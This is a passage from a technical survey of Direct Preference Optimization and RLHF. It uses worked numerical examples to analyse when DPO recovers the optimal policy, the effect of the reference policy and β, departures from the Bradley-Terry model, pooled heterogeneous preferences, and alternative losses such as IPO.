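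Shi and colleagues compared DPO and RLHF in a setting meant to satisfy their Proposition 1, with a 774-million-parameter model and a second model's scores as the true reward. They used an online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons during training. RLHF gained a clear advantage as they raised the reward multiplier from 0.4 to 1 to 4. They attribute this to the online loss, which approximates the penalized objective less well when rewards are large. The two methods can therefore have the same optimum and still produce different policies after training.

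### Which assumptions could be weaker

None of the six assumptions is sufficient without the others. They differ in whether something else could take their place.

| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model | Replaceable by any other known, strictly increasing curve, if the loss uses that curve too. |
| The loss uses the π_ref and β that define π* | Necessary except by coincidence, because other values lead to the policy that is optimal for those values. |
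| The family contains π* | Strictly necessary, because no parameters can produce a policy outside the family. |
| Chains of comparisons link all responses | Necessary if the family contains every policy, but replaceable by restrictions on the family. |
| The loss is the population loss | Replaceable by finite data only if the observed win rates match the true probabilities; otherwise recovery is approximate. |
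| Training returns a global minimizer | Necessary as well as sufficient, given the other five. |

The first row follows from the proof, which requires the logistic function only to be strictly increasing. If people's choices followed the Thurstone model, a developer could put the cumulative normal curve into the loss and the same steps would lead to π*. The proof would not apply if the developer used the logistic loss on such data.

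The middle row of the earlier table illustrates the second assumption. Its policy, (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), is the regularized optimum for the toy rewards when the reference policy is uniform. A developer who mistakenly used a uniform reference in the loss would get this policy and still fit the data perfectly.

The fourth assumption is the least obvious. Suppose the data compare only A with B, and any policy is possible. Then the loss is the same whatever probability the policy gives C, as long as the probabilities of A and B stay in the ratio 1 to 1.631.

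Suppose instead that the model has a single parameter s, and that its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to 0.5, 0.3e^s and 0.2e^(2s). People's preference for B over A has log-odds of 1, so s must be 1. This gives π* exactly, including the probability of 0.529 for C, even though no one has compared C with anything. The restriction on the model determines C's probability from the comparison of A and B. If the true reward of C were 5 instead of 2, the model's probabilities would be wrong, and the loss would not show the error.

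Pukdee and colleagues quantify this idea with the connectivity degree. For any two reward functions in the family, they divide the average squared difference between the functions on the compared pairs by the variance of their difference across the responses of interest. The connectivity degree is the smallest such ratio. If it is above zero, two functions in the family that agree on every compared pair must also agree across the responses of interest, up to a constant for each prompt.

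When only A and B are compared and all three responses are equally important, the connectivity degree is 1.5 for the one-parameter model. For the unrestricted family it is 0, because two reward functions can differ only on C. In the unrestricted case, the connectivity degree reduces to the Fiedler value, a standard measure from graph theory that is positive exactly when the comparisons link all the responses.

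## What the recovered policy is optimal for

The policy π* that the recovery theorem guarantees depends on π_ref and β, which the developer chooses. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the optimum in a form that shows how these choices combine with people's preferences. If people prefer y to y' with probability p, then

π*(y|x)/π*(y'|x) = π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y'|x) × (p/(1−p))^(1/β).

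At β = 1, the optimal odds are the reference odds times the odds that people prefer y. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the preference odds to the tenth power, so a mild preference of 55% to 45% multiplies the reference odds by more than seven.

### The same preferences at different penalties

The table gives π* in the running example for four values of β. The rewards are still 0, 1 and 2, and the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

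| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.915 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 1.028 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.762 | 0.003 |

None of these policies maximizes reward, since that would mean always answering C. At β = 2, the policy is slightly more likely to produce A than B, although people prefer B to A 73.1% of the time. The probabilities of the three answers follow people's order of preference only if β is below about 1.96.

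Each policy fits the comparisons perfectly when the loss uses its own β, so each reaches the same minimum loss of 0.510 (with the three pairs equally common). If the theorem's assumptions hold, a developer can't choose β by checking which value gives the lowest loss on new comparisons. The choice depends on how good the responses are and how far the developer will let the model move from its starting point.

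### The claim that DPO needs an optimum that agrees with people

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under a further condition. For every pair in the data, with y_w the response that people tend to prefer, they require

log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r*(x,y_w) − r*(x,y_l))/β.

By the closed form, this condition holds exactly when π* gives y_w a higher probability than y_l. It fails when the reference policy favours the worse response too strongly. They conclude that in this case RLHF converges to π* and DPO converges to a different policy.

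For example, suppose there are only two responses, D and E, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under π_ref. Let E's reward be higher by 1, and let β = 1. The left side of the condition is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.197 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. The regularized optimum gives D a probability of 0.768 and E 0.232, even though people prefer E 73.1% of the time.

The next table lists the DPO loss for several policies. The third column uses labels in their true proportions, and the last column uses only the labels in which E won.

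| Probability of E | Predicted preference for E | Loss, all labels | Loss, only E's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 (π_ref) | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.232 (π*) | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.696 | 0.105 |
| 0.731 | 0.961 | 0.900 | 0.040 |

With all the labels, the loss is lowest at π*, so DPO and RLHF agree even though the condition fails. A policy that produces D and E equally often has a higher loss than the untrained model, because it implies that 90% of people prefer E.

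The last column shows where the argument goes wrong. To prove that the condition is necessary, Yang and colleagues take a pair that violates it, shift a little probability from y_l to y_w, and calculate that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the labels in which y_w won. The same shift raises the loss on the 26.9% of labels that favour D, and at π* the two effects balance. The calculation also never uses the violation, so it would work just as well for a pair that satisfies the condition, which would contradict the other half of their theorem.

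In their appendix, they accept that the substitution behind DPO holds whether or not π* prefers y_w. They say the disagreement is over the claim that DPO's optimum pushes the ratio between the winner's and the loser's probabilities towards infinity. This can happen when each pair has a single label, because no opposing label limits the ratio. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets have one rater per pair or publish only the majority's choice. The problem can therefore arise in practice, but it comes from having too few labels per pair, whether or not the condition holds. A separate reward model flexible enough to fit every label would diverge on the same data.

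### Recovery and agreement are different questions

Yang and colleagues' condition is therefore about whether π* agrees with people's ranking, not whether DPO recovers π*. They come close to this view in another appendix, where they point out that RLHF also prefers the worse response when the condition fails, and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty.

They think RLHF differs because it makes the trade-off openly. If the result is bad, a developer can inspect the reward model or reduce β, whereas a DPO loss curve doesn't show the problem. They are right about the curve, since in the example the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.582 while the model still answers D 77% of the time. But a developer can reduce β in DPO too, and at β = 0.4 the optimum gives E a probability of 0.575. Computing the DPO loss also produces the log-probabilities needed to check which response the model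 favours.

Yang and colleagues report that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs at β = 0.1 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The average reward gap was only 0.02, or 0.20 after dividing by β, while the reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69. The reward scale probably understates people's preferences, since an average gap of 0.02 would mean that they choose the better response just 50.5% of the time. But even with a gap of 1 for every pair, about 37% of pairs would still fail if the log-ratios followed a normal curve.

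Chen and colleagues got a much lower failure rate by estimating preferences from the share of raters who chose each response. They calculated how often a perfectly trained model would give the preferred response the higher probability, for four open models and a range of β. The median was between 93% and 99%, a failure rate of 1% to 7%. The actual models gave the preferred response the higher probability only 40% to 42% of the time. If their estimates are right, most of the misranking in these models comes from something other than the target π*.

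It's also unclear that a good policy should satisfy the condition for every pair. Long responses have low probabilities, and Chen and colleagues point out that the preferred response is usually the longer one. Even under a policy that mostly writes thorough answers, a thorough answer of 300 tokens may well be less probable than a mediocre one of 100 tokens, because there are many more ways to write a long answer.

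### Changing the target

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same tension as a mismatch between training and use. The loss depends on the policy's odds relative to the reference odds, but a deployed model produces responses from its own probabilities. The training signal for a pair therefore weakens once the policy has improved enough on the reference, even if the model still strongly favours the worse response.

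Dropping the reference from the loss would give E a probability of 0.731 in the two-response example, which agrees with people. But it's equivalent to using a uniform reference, and a uniform distribution over all possible texts is almost entirely gibberish. The penalty would no longer favour the fluent language that the starting model has learned.

Yang and colleagues keep the reference policy and add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for favouring the preferred response. The corresponding loss, constrained preference optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin of γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)) from the difference in implicit reward, where γ sets the strength of the constraint. The policy then has to move further from the reference before it fits the labels.

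For D and E, γ = 0.108 is enough to make the two probabilities equal. The resulting policy scores −0.011 on the original penalized objective, against 0.159 for π* and 0.100 for the untrained model, so CPO achieves agreement by optimizing for a policy other than π*. The margin also becomes enormous for long texts. For a response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, 1/π_ref is about 10^30. The CPO experiments presumably combine their γ of 0.25 with some rescaling.

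In their main experiment, CPO improved modestly on DPO. It won 26.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against a baseline's, and DPO won 25.1%, after a correction for length. The gap was larger when they deliberately made the reference worse by first fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO then won 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO won 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that a poor reference makes π* a poor target. But they did not run two-stage RLHF from the same references, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO and RLHF diverge.

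### Contextual preference accuracy

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define a measure that matches what DPO actually does. Contextual preference accuracy is the probability that a person's choice agrees with the direction in which the policy has moved the odds. If a person prefers y to y', the policy is correct when

π(y|x)/π(y'|x) > π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y'|x),

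and it gets half credit when the two ratios are equal. The untrained model always scores 0.5. In the running example, with the three pairs equally common, the highest possible score is 0.781, because people do not always choose the better response. Every π* reaches this maximum, whatever the value of β.

Wills and colleagues show that a DPO loss close to its minimum guarantees a score close to the maximum on this measure. They also give several reasons why a high score does not establish that the policy's responses are better.

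The score does not depend on how far the odds have moved. The policies for β = 10 and β = 0.5 both score 0.781, but their expected rewards are 0.762 and 1.764. The score also does not depend on where the odds started, so π* for D and E has the maximum score of 0.731 even though it produces the worse response most of the time.

Both responses in a pair can also become less likely. At β = 1 in the running example, A's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.179 and B's from 0.3 to 0.292. The odds of B over A have risen, as people would want, and the lost probability has gone to C, the best response. But it could also have gone to a bad response that nobody compared with the others, and the score would be the same.

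Ranking accuracy, which checks whether the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, is no substitute for win rate, the share of comparisons a model's own responses win. Chen and colleagues found that the two rose together while the model was close to the reference but went in opposite directions once it had moved too far away.

### When the responses come from another policy

The term "reference policy" covers two easily confused roles, producing the responses that people compare and anchoring the penalty in the loss. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, a single model does both. But developers often reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from a different model or from several.

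If the theorem's assumptions hold, a difference between the two roles does not change the recovered policy, because the source of the responses affects only how often each pair occurs. If the comparisons leave gaps, or the policy family does not contain π*, the source can change the result.

If the developer means to use π_ref but puts a different policy in the loss, the target policy changes, and the fitted policy's odds between any two responses are wrong by the same factor as the substitute's odds. A smaller β leaves this factor unchanged but makes the effect of reward differences larger relative to it.

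When the model that produced the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fitting a new reference to the preferred responses by maximum likelihood, which they say helps to reduce the mismatch. In the running example, if the responses come from π_ref, the new reference has probabilities 0.355, 0.342 and 0.304, the same as the earlier result of fine-tuning on the winners. DPO at β = 1 then converges to 0.100, 0.263 and 0.636, instead of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. This policy has a higher expected reward, but it is further from the original model than the chosen β was meant to allow, because the preferences count twice, once in the reference and again in the loss. Fitting the reference to both responses in each pair would recover π_ref, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

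The source matters even more if it also determines the labels. Developers sometimes take the winning responses from a strong model and the losing ones from a weak model, without asking anyone to compare them. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if the winners and losers are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, then DPO converges to a policy proportional to

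π_ref(y|x) × (π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

In effect, the reward is log(π_w/π_l), which measures how typical a response is of the strong model. The preference data fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly under this reward, so the theorem applies, but the recovered policy is optimal for this reward and not for people's preferences. If β = 1 and the losers come from π_ref, the recovered policy is a copy of the strong model.

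The formula doesn't apply to pairs that people have compared, because the winner and loser are then not independent. In the running example, with both responses drawn from π_ref, it would give 0.211, 0.304 and 0.485 rather than π*.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, make the broader criticism that DPO is sensitive to a wrong reference policy. They define the reference as the policy that produced the responses, which developers may have to estimate. Their method estimates how often people would prefer a policy's responses to the reference's. It combines a model of people's preferences with a correction based on the actual labels, and the estimate converges to the true rate if either the preference model or the reference is right.

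They support the criticism with bounds on how far each method can fall short of the highest possible expected reward. The bound for DPO includes a term proportional to the error in the reference, while the bound for their method multiplies this error by the error in the estimated reward. But these are upper limits, and they measure the shortfall from the reward maximizer rather than from π*. If the policy family is unrestricted and the comparisons link all the responses, a wrong reference changes the recovered policy but not the implicit reward differences.

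In their summarization experiment, they used a reference model trained on a different dataset, and their method clearly beat DPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They think the wrong reference probably contributed to DPO's poor result. In a dialogue task, where they trained the reference themselves, one version of their method did about as well as DPO and another did better. They did not run DPO on the same task with both a right and a wrong reference, so the results can't separate the effect of the reference from the other differences between the methods.

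## Do people's preferences fit the assumed model?

The recovery theorem's first assumption is that a reward function generates people's choices through the logistic curve. This assumption can fail even if every person is careful and consistent. When it fails, no reward function reproduces the preference probabilities, so DPO has no true reward to recover, and more data or a larger model doesn't help.

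### Log-odds that add up

For any two responses y and y' to a prompt, let ℓ(y,y') be the log-odds that people prefer y to y'. Under a Bradley-Terry model each of these is a difference between two rewards, so they cancel around any triangle of responses:

ℓ(y₁,y₂) + ℓ(y₂,y₃) + ℓ(y₃,y₁) = 0.

This condition is also sufficient. To prove it, Wills and colleagues pick any response y₀ and give every response a reward equal to its log-odds against y₀. Applying the condition to y, y' and y₀ then shows that ℓ(y,y') equals the difference between the rewards of y and y'. Checking every triple therefore shows whether a Bradley-Terry model fits, provided that all the preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

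The best-known way to fail the test is a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which people prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, each with probability 2/3. Each log-odds is log 2, or 0.693, so the sum is 2.079 rather than 0. No rewards can produce these preferences, because y₁ would need a higher reward than y₂, y₂ a higher reward than y₃, and y₃ a higher reward than y₁.

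Preferences with a consistent order can also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that the log-odds are 1 for B over A, 1 for C over B and 3 for C over A. Most people then prefer C to B and B to A, and most also prefer C to A. But a Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two log-odds gives their sum, 2, for C over A. It predicts that people choose C over A 88.1% of the time, while they actually do so 95.3% of the time.

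Even a slightly different choice curve breaks the condition. Under the Thurstone model, two equal steps that each have log-odds of 1 combine to give log-odds of 2.10 instead of 2. Using the right curve in the loss would fix this small violation, but no increasing curve can fit a cycle of preferences.

### The loss that no added capacity removes

Wills and colleagues turn the triangle test into a single number, the triangle-curl I. For three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the pairs, they add up the log-odds around the triangle and square the total, then average this square over all prompts and triples. They prove that I is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, ignoring responses that never occur.

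A positive I can put a floor under the DPO loss. Compare DPO with an ideal predictor that gives every pair its own probability, with no need for consistency between pairs. The difference between their losses is the excess loss. For the best member of a family of reward functions,

excess loss ≤ approximation term + I/24.

The approximation term measures how far the family is from the scores that best fit the log-odds, and it is zero if the family contains every reward function. If all the true and modelled preference probabilities also lie between δ and 1 − δ, for some δ above zero, then

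excess loss ≥ δ²I/6.

Both bounds come from the same calculation. The least-squares fit to the log-odds scores each response by its average log-odds against a randomly drawn response, and leaves a mean squared error of I/3. The excess logistic loss is at most 1/8 of the squared error in log-odds, because the curvature of the loss never exceeds 1/4. When the probabilities stay between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²/2 times the squared error.

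The table applies the bounds to the two examples, with three equally common responses and both members of each pair drawn independently.

| Preferences | I | Lower bound | Actual minimum excess loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, each probability 2/3 | 0.961 | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Consistent order, log-odds 1, 1 and 3 | 0.222 | 0.0001 | 0.0039 | 0.0093 |

The upper bound is nearly exact for the cycle, where every probability is close to one half. The lower bound gives almost no information for the ordered example, because one probability is close to 1, which forces δ to be small.

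Wills and colleagues also work out the approximation term for a standard type of neural network. It shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper and wider, but the quantity I stays the same, since it depends only on people's preferences and on how the developer draws the responses. If the network's scores have a fixed limit and the preferences are bounded away from certainty, the lower bound applies at every network size.

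A model with excess loss can still predict correctly which response people prefer. In the ordered example, the best-fitting rewards rank C above B and B above A, so the policy reaches the highest possible contextual preference accuracy. In the cycle, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. DPO then leaves the reference policy unchanged, even though people's choices between any two responses are far from random.

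### Data that fit the model by construction

Pukdee and colleagues start from the records in the data and ask which of them a Bradley-Terry model can describe. Let P(y,y') be the probability that a record for a given prompt has y as the winner and y' as the loser. A Bradley-Terry model fits exactly when there is a positive function h such that

P(y,y')/P(y',y) = h(y)/h(y')

for every pair in the data. In the running example, h is 1, e and e² for A, B and C, the exponentials of their rewards.

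One way to guarantee this is to generate winners and losers separately. If winners come from a distribution p₊ and losers, independently, from a distribution p₋, then P(y,y') = p₊(y)p₋(y'). Given that a record contains y and y', the log-odds that y is the winner are

log( p₊(y)p₋(y') / (p₊(y')p₋(y)) ) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)) − log(p₊(y')/p₋(y')).

The right-hand side is a score for y minus a score for y', so the Bradley-Terry model holds with r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). With this reward in the closed form for π*, the DPO loss has its minimum at

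π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × (p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x))^(1/β).

Pan and colleagues obtained this formula for winners from a strong model and losers from a weak one. Such comparisons pass the triangle test whichever two generators are used.

Suppose that the good generator produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the bad one with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ratios of good to bad are 1/3, 1 and 5. With the usual reference policy (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) and β = 1, DPO converges to probabilities of 0.114, 0.205 and 0.682, so it produces C more often than the good generator does. At β = 0.5 the probability of C rises to 0.934.

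The reward in this construction need not reflect quality. If the good generator opens half of its answers with a stock phrase and the bad one opens 1% that way, an answer with the phrase gets log 99, or about 4.6, more reward than an otherwise identical answer without it, even if nobody likes the phrase. The guarantee applies to only one pair of generators at a time. If a dataset mixes records from several pairs of generators for the same prompt, winners and losers are generally no longer independent, and the log-odds need not be additive.

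Pukdee and colleagues prove a partial converse. If preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, then some pair of independent distributions would produce the same preference probabilities. In the running example, losers could be drawn uniformly and winners with probabilities 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. But the recorded winners and losers need not have been drawn independently. When people compare two different responses, the winner and loser are never the same, which rules out independence.

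### The closest Bradley-Terry model

The KL decomposition of the loss still holds when no Bradley-Terry model fits, so DPO with an unrestricted policy family finds the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair occurs. The weights now determine how the remaining error is distributed across pairs.

The ordered example shows the size of the effect. The log-odds stay at 1, 1 and 3, while the share of comparisons between A and C varies across the table. The other two pairs split the remaining comparisons equally.

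| Share of A–C comparisons | Fitted rewards for A, B, C | DPO policy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0, 1.07, 2.13 | 0.163, 0.285, 0.552 |
| 33% | 0, 1.19, 2.39 | 0.136, 0.270, 0.594 |
| 80% | 0, 1.41, 2.82 | 0.099, 0.242, 0.659 |

The preferences are identical in all three rows and the data are unlimited, yet the developer gets three different policies.

Two-stage RLHF has the same problem, so switching between it and DPO does not help. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that the two methods reach the same policy even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, as long as the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimizer with finite rewards and the reward model and policy are both unrestricted. In RLHF's first stage, the loss of any reward function equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for it, so the two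 losses have matching minimizers.

### Pooling people who differ

When preferences fail the triangle test, the most likely reason is that they come from more than one person. Suppose half of the raters have rewards of 0, 2 and 4 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent or click at random. Each half follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly.

| Comparison | First half | Second half | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
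|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
| C over B | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
| C over A | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.741 | 1.05 |

The first two log-odds add up to 1.60, but the third is 1.05, even though nobody in this population prefers A to C and there is no cycle. The mismatch comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The first half already choose B over A 88% of the time, so doubling the difference in reward can raise their share by only 10 percentage points, and averaging in the indifferent people halves that gain.

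With the three pairs equally common, the closest Bradley-Terry model has rewards of 0, 0.63 and 1.26. The average rewards in the population are 0, 1 and 2, as in the running example. If the developer wants to maximize average reward under the usual penalty, the right policy has probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, but DPO converges to 0.283, 0.319 and 0.399. This mismatch is hard to detect from the loss, which is only 0.0035 above the lowest value any predictor could reach.

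Average reward is a natural target, but not the only possible one. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide people into types, each with its own reward function. Because comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant, Shirali et al. look for ways of combining the types that give the same ranking of responses whatever those constants are. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums do, and weighting each person equally gives the average. This rules out maximizing the reward of the worst-off type, for example. They acknowledge that the choice of weights is a social question, and that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

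Shirali and colleagues adapt an earlier result on reward models to show that DPO instead ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a response drawn at random from the data. DPO multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that increases with its Borda count. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by reward if everyone has the same rewards, but it may not if people's rewards differ.

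In one example, 90% of people slightly prefer y₂ to y₁, with a reward gap of 0.5, while the other 10% find y₂ offensive and prefer y₁, with a reward gap of 10.5. People choose y₂ about 56% of the time, so DPO raises its odds, although its average reward is 0.6 lower than that of y₁. In another example, one type of reader strongly favours long summaries, a second strongly favours short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium ones. Readers choose medium summaries slightly more than half the time against either alternative, so DPO raises their odds, although they have the lowest average reward.

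The Borda ranking also depends on which responses appear in the data. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two types and three responses in which y₁ and y₂ are almost tied. Raising the share of the third response from 2% to 4% moves y₁ ahead of y₂, even though the preferences do not change and y₂ still has the higher average reward.

### What annotator information buys

When people's preferences differ, a dataset that doesn't record who gave each label isn't enough to recover their average reward. If everyone prefers y to y' with probability 2/3, the average difference in reward is log 2, or 0.69. If half of the people prefer y with probability 0.967 and the other half with probability 0.367, the pooled probability is still 2/3, but the average difference in reward is 1.41. Anonymous labels look the same in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably rank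 responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

A small amount of information helps. Their first method needs only pairs of labels from the same person, without any knowledge of that person's type. From these it estimates V, how much the difference in reward between two responses varies across people. It then corrects the predicted preference probability for an average difference d:

P ≈ σ(d) + ½σ''(d)V,

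where σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the example with the indifferent half, the average difference between C and A is 2 and V is 4. Plain DPO would assign this difference a probability of 0.881, while the corrected formula gives 0.721. The true pooled probability is 0.741, so most of the error disappears.

Pairs of labels from the same person provide information about V because people with strong preferences answer consistently. In this population, two independent judgments of B against A would both favour B 51.3% of the time if they came from the same person, and 47.7% of the time if they came from two different people. The method estimates V from that gap, giving 0.94 for this pair when the true value is 1. In a simulation with three types and 40 possible responses, DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the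 highest average reward. The correction is approximate, even with unlimited data.

Exact recovery is possible with much richer data. Suppose the types are equally common and one member of every type labels each comparison. Shirali and colleagues keep only the comparisons on which all the types agree. Among these, the log-odds that the unanimous choice is y rather than y' equal the number of types times the average difference in reward. Minimizing the DPO loss on these labels, with the implicit reward difference multiplied by the number of types, therefore gives the policy that is optimal for average reward.

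This works exactly in the example. Both halves choose C over A with probability 0.982 × 0.5 = 0.491, and both choose A with probability 0.009. The log-odds are 4, and dividing by the number of types gives 2, the average difference. But the two halves disagree on 50% of comparisons, and the method discards those. With ten types who were nearly indifferent, it would keep about 1 comparison in 500.

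Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that recovers the right policy can also use the disagreements if there are more than three types, people follow Bradley-Terry models, and the loss depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference. At the right policy, the slope of the loss must average to zero for every possible combination of the types' preferences. By considering extreme combinations, they show that the slope for one pattern of disagreement determines the slope for the pattern with a single vote reversed. With four or more types, some patterns allow two reversals that still leave a disagreement, and the resulting equations hold only if all these slopes are zero, so the disagreements don't affect training.

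The result applies to direct methods, which never build a reward model. A developer who knows each rater's type can fit a reward model for each type, average the models, relabel the comparisons with the average, and run DPO. This uses all the data but requires training and storing several models.

Shirali and colleagues also tested the unanimous-label loss on Llama-3-8B, using simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The trained policy agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. They drew labels repeatedly until the three types of rater agreed, so the comparison leaves out the labels that the method would discard in practice.

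### How far average utility can fall

The examples so far don't show how bad the worst case is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this with a ratio from voting theory. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method returns, in the worst case over populations. In the paper's model, each person assigns every response y a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y' with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y'))), where a larger k means people choose the response with higher utility more reliably.

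If each person gives one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2. At k = 5, where a person picks the better response 99.3% of the time when the difference is as large as possible, the exact bound is 2.53. The proof uses a small minority who care a great deal about one response and a large majority who mildly prefer all the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison is equally likely to go either way, so no method can identify the response the minority cares about.

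DPO does worse than this minimum. DPO and RLHF return the same policy in this setting, which assumes the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Without a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, the distortion of both is at least about k for large k, twice the minimum. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in k. In the example that shows this, people rarely compare responses a and b with each other, and the fitted rewards put them in the wrong order because the fit depends mostly on comparisons with a third response c. The reference policy almost never produces c, so the limit restricts the policy almost entirely to a and b.

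Nash learning from human feedback avoids the extra loss. It drops the reward model and searches for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable level, whatever the reference policy or the pairs in the data. But the exponential bound for DPO depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy produces. Whether the bound holds when the two distributions are the same is an open question.

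### Measured departures

The evidence that people depart from the assumed model comes mostly from research outside language models. Xu and colleagues cite experiments going back to the 1950s in which people's preferences were intransitive or changed with context. In the best known, Amos Tversky's 1969 study, some participants chose the gamble with the larger prize when the odds were similar but the likelier one when the odds were far apart, so their preferences formed cycles. Azar and colleagues point to a 2023 paper on the Elo rating system by Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, subtitled "Real-world games are transitive, not additive". The preferences in the ordered example are also transitive but not additive.

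Opinion surveys give an indirect measure of how much pooling matters. Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimated each answer's reward for three political groups, and calculated Borda rankings. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the ranking, and for 136 it could change the top answer. But they inferred the comparisons from people's choices among all the options, so these figures come from a model fitted to the surveys rather than from observed comparisons. On most questions, the Borda ranking agreed with the ranking by average reward.

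Dong and colleagues looked for this misfit in real preference data, including the MT-Bench collection of judgments on chatbot answers. They split the excess loss of a reward model into two parts. The embedding loss comes from different responses that the model represents identically, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no reward function can reproduce. As the representation became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. A coarse representation hides disagreements by treating different responses as the same. In their cycle example, a model that represents all three responses identically has no agreement cost.

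They conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse, and report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. But with unlimited data and an otherwise unrestricted model, the lowest attainable loss can't rise as the representation becomes more detailed, because a more detailed representation can always reproduce the rewards of a coarser one. In the cycle example, the total is the same for every representation. The intermediate optimum in the experiments probably comes from limited data or imperfect training. The rising agreement cost is still evidence that real preferences depart from the model.

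No one has yet measured triangle-curl on the datasets used to train language models, and Wills and colleagues list a practical estimator as future work. Measuring it is difficult because most datasets have one label per pair, while a test needs many labels on each pair formed by the same three responses. A developer would need about 190 labels per pair to detect the mismatch of 0.55 in the pooled example at two standard errors.

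Ties are a more obvious departure. The Bradley-Terry model gives them no probability, so developers usually discard them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that Meta's developers dropped pairs of similar responses when they used DPO on Llama 3. Whether this is harmless depends on how ties arise. Under Davidson's model, the odds of a win against a loss are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the remaining labels still fit it. Under Rao and Kupper's model, people declare a tie when the difference between two responses falls below a threshold, and the remaining labels no longer fit. If equally good responses tie half the time under this model, the log-odds in the running example after discarding ties are 1.47 for B over A, 1.47 for C over B and 2.80 for C over A, rather than the 2.94 that additivity requires.

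### Losses that drop the Bradley-Terry model

Azar and colleagues propose the most direct replacement, identity preference optimization (IPO). It changes the objective. The reward of a response becomes its Borda count, the probability that people prefer it to a random response from the data, and the policy maximizes this minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference, where τ plays the role of β. Since the Borda count exists for any preferences, there is no model of choice to be wrong about. The corresponding loss for each comparison is

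( log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2τ) )².

Identity preference optimization (IPO) pulls the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed value, while DPO can keep increasing the difference when the labels on a pair are unanimous.

In the running example, if the three responses are equally common in the data, their Borda counts are 0.296, 0.500 and 0.704. At τ = 1 the optimal probabilities are 0.428, 0.315 and 0.257, close to the reference because the new rewards span a much narrower range. At τ = 0.2 they are 0.174, 0.290 and 0.536, almost the same as π* at β = 1. The two methods can therefore agree closely even when the Bradley-Terry model is true.

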